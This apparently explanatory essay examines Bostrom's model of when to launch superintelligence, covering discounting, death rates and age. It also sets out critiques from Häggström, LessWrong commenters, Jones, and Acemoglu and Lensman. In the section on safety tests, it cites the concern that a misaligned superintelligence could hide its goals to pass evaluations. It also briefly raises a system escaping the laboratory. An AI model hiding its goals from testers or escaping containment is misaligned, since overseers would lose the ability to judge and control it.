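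Discounting can change the answer from launching now to never launching. Suppose the risk is 50 percent and safety research does not reduce it. Without discounting, launching gives people an expected 700 years of life, half of 1,400, compared with 40 if they never launch, so they should launch now. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the 1,400 years are worth only about 33 of today's years, because nearly all of them are far in the future, and the 40 years are worth 18. Half of 33 is less than 18, so people should never launch.

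The answer "never" assumes no progress on safety. If the risk fell by 10 percent a year, people with a 3 percent discount rate should wait about 11 years.

Bostrom then supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now. The prize doubles to about 65, and half of that is more than 18, so the best choice is again to launch immediately. Nobody knows whether life would be twice as good, yet this assumption alone changes the answer from never launching to launching immediately.

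His last adjustment is for caution. Most people would refuse a coin flip between dying now and doubling the years they have left, so he assumes that extra years are worth less as a life gets longer. He takes the rate of decline from research on how people choose between shorter and longer lives. At that rate, and ignoring discounting, someone with 40 years left would refuse a coin flip between death and 80 years but accept one between death and about 102. Many people would probably refuse that too. The research is also weak evidence about lives that last for centuries, since nobody has had to make choices about lives that long.

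These adjustments pull in different directions in the main example, where the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year:

| Assumptions | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | None |
| The same, with extra years worth less in a longer life | 1.1 years |

Even under the last set of assumptions, people facing a starting risk of 50 percent should wait 8.4 years and then launch with about a 21 percent chance of killing everyone.

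### How many people die in a year of delay

The number of people who would die during a delay is a large part of the case for hurrying. Bostrom puts it at 170,000 a day. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.76 percent of the world's 8.2 billion people. But his formulas use an annual death rate, m₀, of 2.5 percent, which is more than three times as high. At that rate, about 200 million people would die in the first year, or more than 500,000 a day.

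The two figures differ because the world's population is fairly young. The average person has about 40 years left, and most people alive today will die decades from now. A constant death rate of 2.5 percent gives the right average remaining lifespan but moves many of those deaths into the next few years. This doesn't affect the launch-or-never model, which uses only the average, but it matters when deciding whether to wait a few years, because the harm of waiting is the deaths in those years.

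Bostrom's appendices don't address this gap. He tests other death rates, but not the actual rate, and those he tests apply only once a system is ready to launch. He tries 5 percent, in case nearly finished AI makes the world more dangerous, and 1/1,400, in case doctors learn to stop aging without superintelligence.

The launch rule still works when the death rate changes over time, as long as m₀ is the rate when the decision is made. With a death rate of 0.76 percent instead of 2.5 percent, the launch level in the main example falls from 18.6 percent to about 6 percent, and the best wait grows from eight months to about 11 years. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, which shortens the wait a little. At a rate of 1 percent, the best wait would be between eight and nine years.

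Counting lives gives a similar answer. Suppose people delay a launch that has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. In the first year of delay, 62 million people die. Launching immediately would have saved about 50 million of them on average, because it had an 80 percent chance of success. Over the same year, the risk falls from 20 percent to 18 percent, which prevents 164 million expected deaths in a population of 8.2 billion. The delay therefore saves more than three times as many people as it loses. Waiting stops being worthwhile only when the risk is so low that another year of research can't reduce it by much.

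The correction makes less difference when Bostrom's other adjustments are included. With a 3 percent discount rate and life twice as good after launch, he finds that people in the main example should launch immediately. With the actual death rate, they should wait about 2.4 years.

The daily death toll may also overstate the harm of delay, because using it as the measure means assuming that superintelligence would prevent nearly every death and that people everywhere would get the treatments. Millions of people already die each year of illnesses that existing medicine can prevent or cure, so inventing a treatment isn't always enough. If superintelligence prevented only half of all deaths, each year of delay would lead to about half as many additional deaths.

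### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The calculation so far assumes that the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks safety research would go much faster once researchers had the finished system to study, so he divides the wait into the time before the system is ready and the pause between then and its launch. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning that developers should build the system quickly, then pause briefly before they deploy it widely.

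In one of his scenarios, a system is ready now. Research lowers the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, then 25 percent a year for one year, 5 percent a year for the next five and 2 percent a year after that. A risk of 20 percent would fall to about 14 percent within four months and to 10.5 percent after 1.3 years. Five more years would bring it down only to about 8 percent. The best pause is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent or more.

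In another scenario, the system is five years away, and research lowers the risk by 5 percent a year until it arrives. If the risk today were 20 percent and people could speed up development as much as they liked, they should build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Research during the five-year wait would lower the risk too little to justify the deaths in that time.

This result depends on rates that Bostrom made up to illustrate the idea, and he asks readers not to fixate on them. The death rate of 2.5 percent also overstates the harm of the slow years. All the danger in the model comes at launch, as if a finished system were harmless while researchers studied it. If the system could escape from the laboratory, people would face much of the risk before the pause had done any good.

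The two halves of the advice may also conflict, because developers who race to finish first are unlikely to have much of a lead to use for a pause. Governments could require everyone to pause, but they would have less time to negotiate an agreement and train inspectors. Bostrom accepts that a badly run pause could backfire in many ways and that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

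He also considers what people could learn from safety tests. In this version, nobody knows how dangerous the new system is, with possible risks ranging from 1 to 99 percent. Researchers test it each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance that it fails a test equals the risk at the time. People then launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In one scenario, the tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, with slightly more risk at launch. In another, they lengthen it from 3.9 years to about 5 and lower the risk from 23 percent to 21.

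These tests are crude, because a system with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. Real tests might be worse, because, as Häggström points out, a misaligned superintelligence could recognize its situation and hide its goals. He cites growing evidence that current AI systems are starting to show this kind of situational awareness. If the most dangerous systems were the best at passing, a string of good results could encourage people to launch when they should wait.

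### Old and young, rich and poor

The launch date that is best for humanity on average isn't best for everyone. An 85-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 10 percent chance of dying within a year. If the risk from launching falls by 10 percent a year, then under the launch rule she should accept any risk below about 48 percent, so if the risk is 20 percent, she should want to launch now. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that superintelligence is supposed to provide, so at first he gains nothing by hurrying. His risk of death will rise as he ages, but he should probably want to wait two decades or more.

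Bostrom asks how the best date would change if society gave extra weight to people who are badly off, an approach called prioritarianism. People who are old, ill, poor or miserable have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. The old and the ill also can't wait for better odds. Prioritarianism would therefore make the best date earlier.

One complication is that poor countries have younger populations, and young people have more time to wait. Bostrom replies that people in poor countries still have fewer years of life left on average than people in rich ones, though their younger age narrows the difference.

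He also considers the view that a life is like a cup that is full at about 70, so that later years add little. On this view, the young are the ones who are badly off, because they might die before their cups are full, and people should wait much longer. He rejects this view because the illness and loneliness that now come with old age may be the only reason people value it less. Even so, many old people want to keep living. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

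That is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they are worse off than the young in the way that matters here. A child who died at ten in a failed launch would have had far less life than someone who died of old age at 85. Giving priority to whoever has had the least life would favor the child. Bostrom rejects this priority as well. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless treated, when there is only one dose. He thinks their claims are equally strong, even though the 10-year-old has had less life so far. But both would die at the same age if untreated, so the example doesn't settle a case in which one person might die at ten and the other at 85.

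### Objections from Häggström and LessWrong

Häggström was dismayed that Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make people worry about human extinction, left future generations out of his analysis. Häggström calls the restriction to people alive today "a kind of deniability clause," because Bostrom can answer objections to the reckless conclusions by saying they are only what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks a researcher is responsible for which analysis he publishes first, especially if superintelligence could arrive before he finishes the second.

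Bostrom replied to similar complaints on LessWrong that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view, all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more complex view and thinks it is useful to examine the parts one at a time. He had also published several papers from the impersonal perspective and asked whether critics thought those were wrong too.

That is a reasonable defense of the method, and the paper's subtitle does limit its scope to "existing people." But he also writes that surgery is "the appropriate analogy" for superintelligence, without adding that this holds only on one moral view. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, objected to this in particular, arguing that by the same reasoning every earlier generation should have bet humanity's survival on a slim chance of living forever. The launch-or-never model does imply this. A medieval king with 40 years left would have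 gained life expectancy by drinking a potion that had a 5 percent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years and otherwise killed them all.

Other critics think the model misrepresents even people alive today. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit points out that people want their children to be happy and the world to continue, and that a count of healthy years of life leaves much of this out. Häggström adds that most ordinary people wouldn't accept a 20 percent or even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000, and would find the question absurd. He regards overriding their wishes for the sake of their life expectancy as a kind of paternalism, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

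Bostrom considers how people feel about their families. Grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake, and he expects the two to roughly cancel out. This doesn't answer Kulveit's point about the world continuing, which Bostrom agreed would need separate study.

How much people care about humanity's future is partly a question of fact. Bostrom noted that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on storing nuclear waste safely or preventing climate change. Another commenter cited a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked most directly. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none. He is right that the model requires complete indifference. Because dates near the best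 one are almost as good, even a modest concern for the future would move the best date by years.

Bostrom writes in a footnote that the risk could stand for the share of humanity that dies in the launch. One reader used this to argue that launching at a 97 percent risk would be like killing 97 percent of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that killing people chosen by lottery may be wrong for reasons that don't apply to letting technology advance, and that it would leave the survivors and the dead very unequal. The reader's comparison still has some force, since killing 97 percent of people would at least leave survivors to rebuild.

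Immediate death is also the worst outcome in the model. A commenter called cousin_it worried that powerful people might control superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Even then, if a year of servitude were as bad as a year of good life is good, people would gain from launching unless servitude were nearly as likely as success. But many people think extreme suffering is much worse than ordinary happiness is good, and for them even a small chance of it could outweigh the benefits of launching.

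Several readers asked why Bostrom hadn't estimated the chance that doctors would learn to slow aging without superintelligence, since he concedes that this could justify a much longer wait. He replied that progress has been slow so far and that weaker AI might speed it up, which he sees as another reason to pause as late as possible. He also thinks there is some chance that freezing people after death can already preserve them, though very few choose it.

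An impersonal version of the calculation shows how much the result depends on the moral view. Bostrom cites an earlier model by Binder (2021), *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, which weighs the risk of launching against the risk that something else destroys humanity first. The case against waiting then depends on the yearly chance of extinction from other causes instead of the death rate. If that chance is 0.1 percent and superintelligence would remove it, people in the main example should wait about 29 years instead of eight months. At 1 percent, they should wait about eight years.

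### Jones on growth and extinction

Charles Jones (2024), an economist at Stanford, weighs economic growth against the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma*. In his simplest model, each year that AI runs makes everyone 10 percent richer but carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. People have to decide how long to run it before they switch it off and live on what they have gained.

Running AI for one more year gives each person a gain worth about a tenth of a year's consumption and a loss of 1 percent of the value of their life. The gain and loss are equal when a life is worth ten times a year's consumption, so people should stop running AI at that point. Jones starts with a value of about six, so AI is worth the risk at first. As people get richer, staying alive matters more to them relative to extra money, so the value rises until it reaches ten.

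How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra money matters less as people get richer. If each doubling of income is worth as much as the one before, people should run AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich but carry about a 33 percent chance of extinction. If each doubling is worth only half as much as the one before, they should stop after about four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent risk of extinction. Economists have found evidence for both assumptions, so the model doesn't settle which policy is right.

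If AI also helps people live longer, the total risk they should accept rises greatly, as Bostrom notes, and Jones's answer moves much closer to Bostrom's. A tenth car adds little to a rich person's life, but another healthy decade may be worth as much to her as to anyone else. The strongest case for taking a large risk therefore depends on cures that lengthen life, and someone who expects AI mainly to make people richer has reason to be much more cautious.

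Jones's model does not include safety research that lowers the risk over time, so nobody gains by waiting to start. In Bostrom's model, people take the risk once, at launch, and stopping afterward has no benefit. If AI becomes dangerous gradually, through many systems and many years of use, when to stop may be the more useful question. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single moment of launch but expects his main points to carry over to a more gradual arrival.

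### Acemoglu and Lensman on gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) replace the single launch with a model in which each industry decides when to switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology is prone to a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the industries that have adopted the technology can't switch back.

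People learn by waiting, since each year without a disaster is evidence that the technology is safe. Suppose they start out thinking the technology has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous technology would cause a disaster at a rate of 20 percent a year. After five years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 27 percent, and after ten years to about 12 percent.

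Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. Industries where a disaster would do little damage can adopt it first. Unregulated companies will often adopt it too quickly, because other people bear part of the damage. The same tax on every industry helps but usually isn't enough, since a mistake in one industry may do far more harm than in another.

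Their most surprising result is that faster progress can justify slower adoption. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's power, a technology that improves quickly also becomes more dangerous quickly. The benefits grow too, but people can still get most of them later, once they know more.

The model measures the harm of delay as lost output, so it gives no special weight to a patient who dies before hospitals adopt a treatment. A government using the model would have to account for those deaths separately, and might then let hospitals adopt treatments earlier than the model's results imply.

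It also assumes that people survive the disaster and learn from it. That is reasonable for most of the uses that present-harms critics want to restrict, such as automated welfare decisions, because a state can try the software in one office and stop if it makes too many mistakes, but not for a system that could kill everyone the first time it failed. If nobody has built such a system yet, years without a disaster are also weak evidence about it, because the older systems may not have been capable of causing one.
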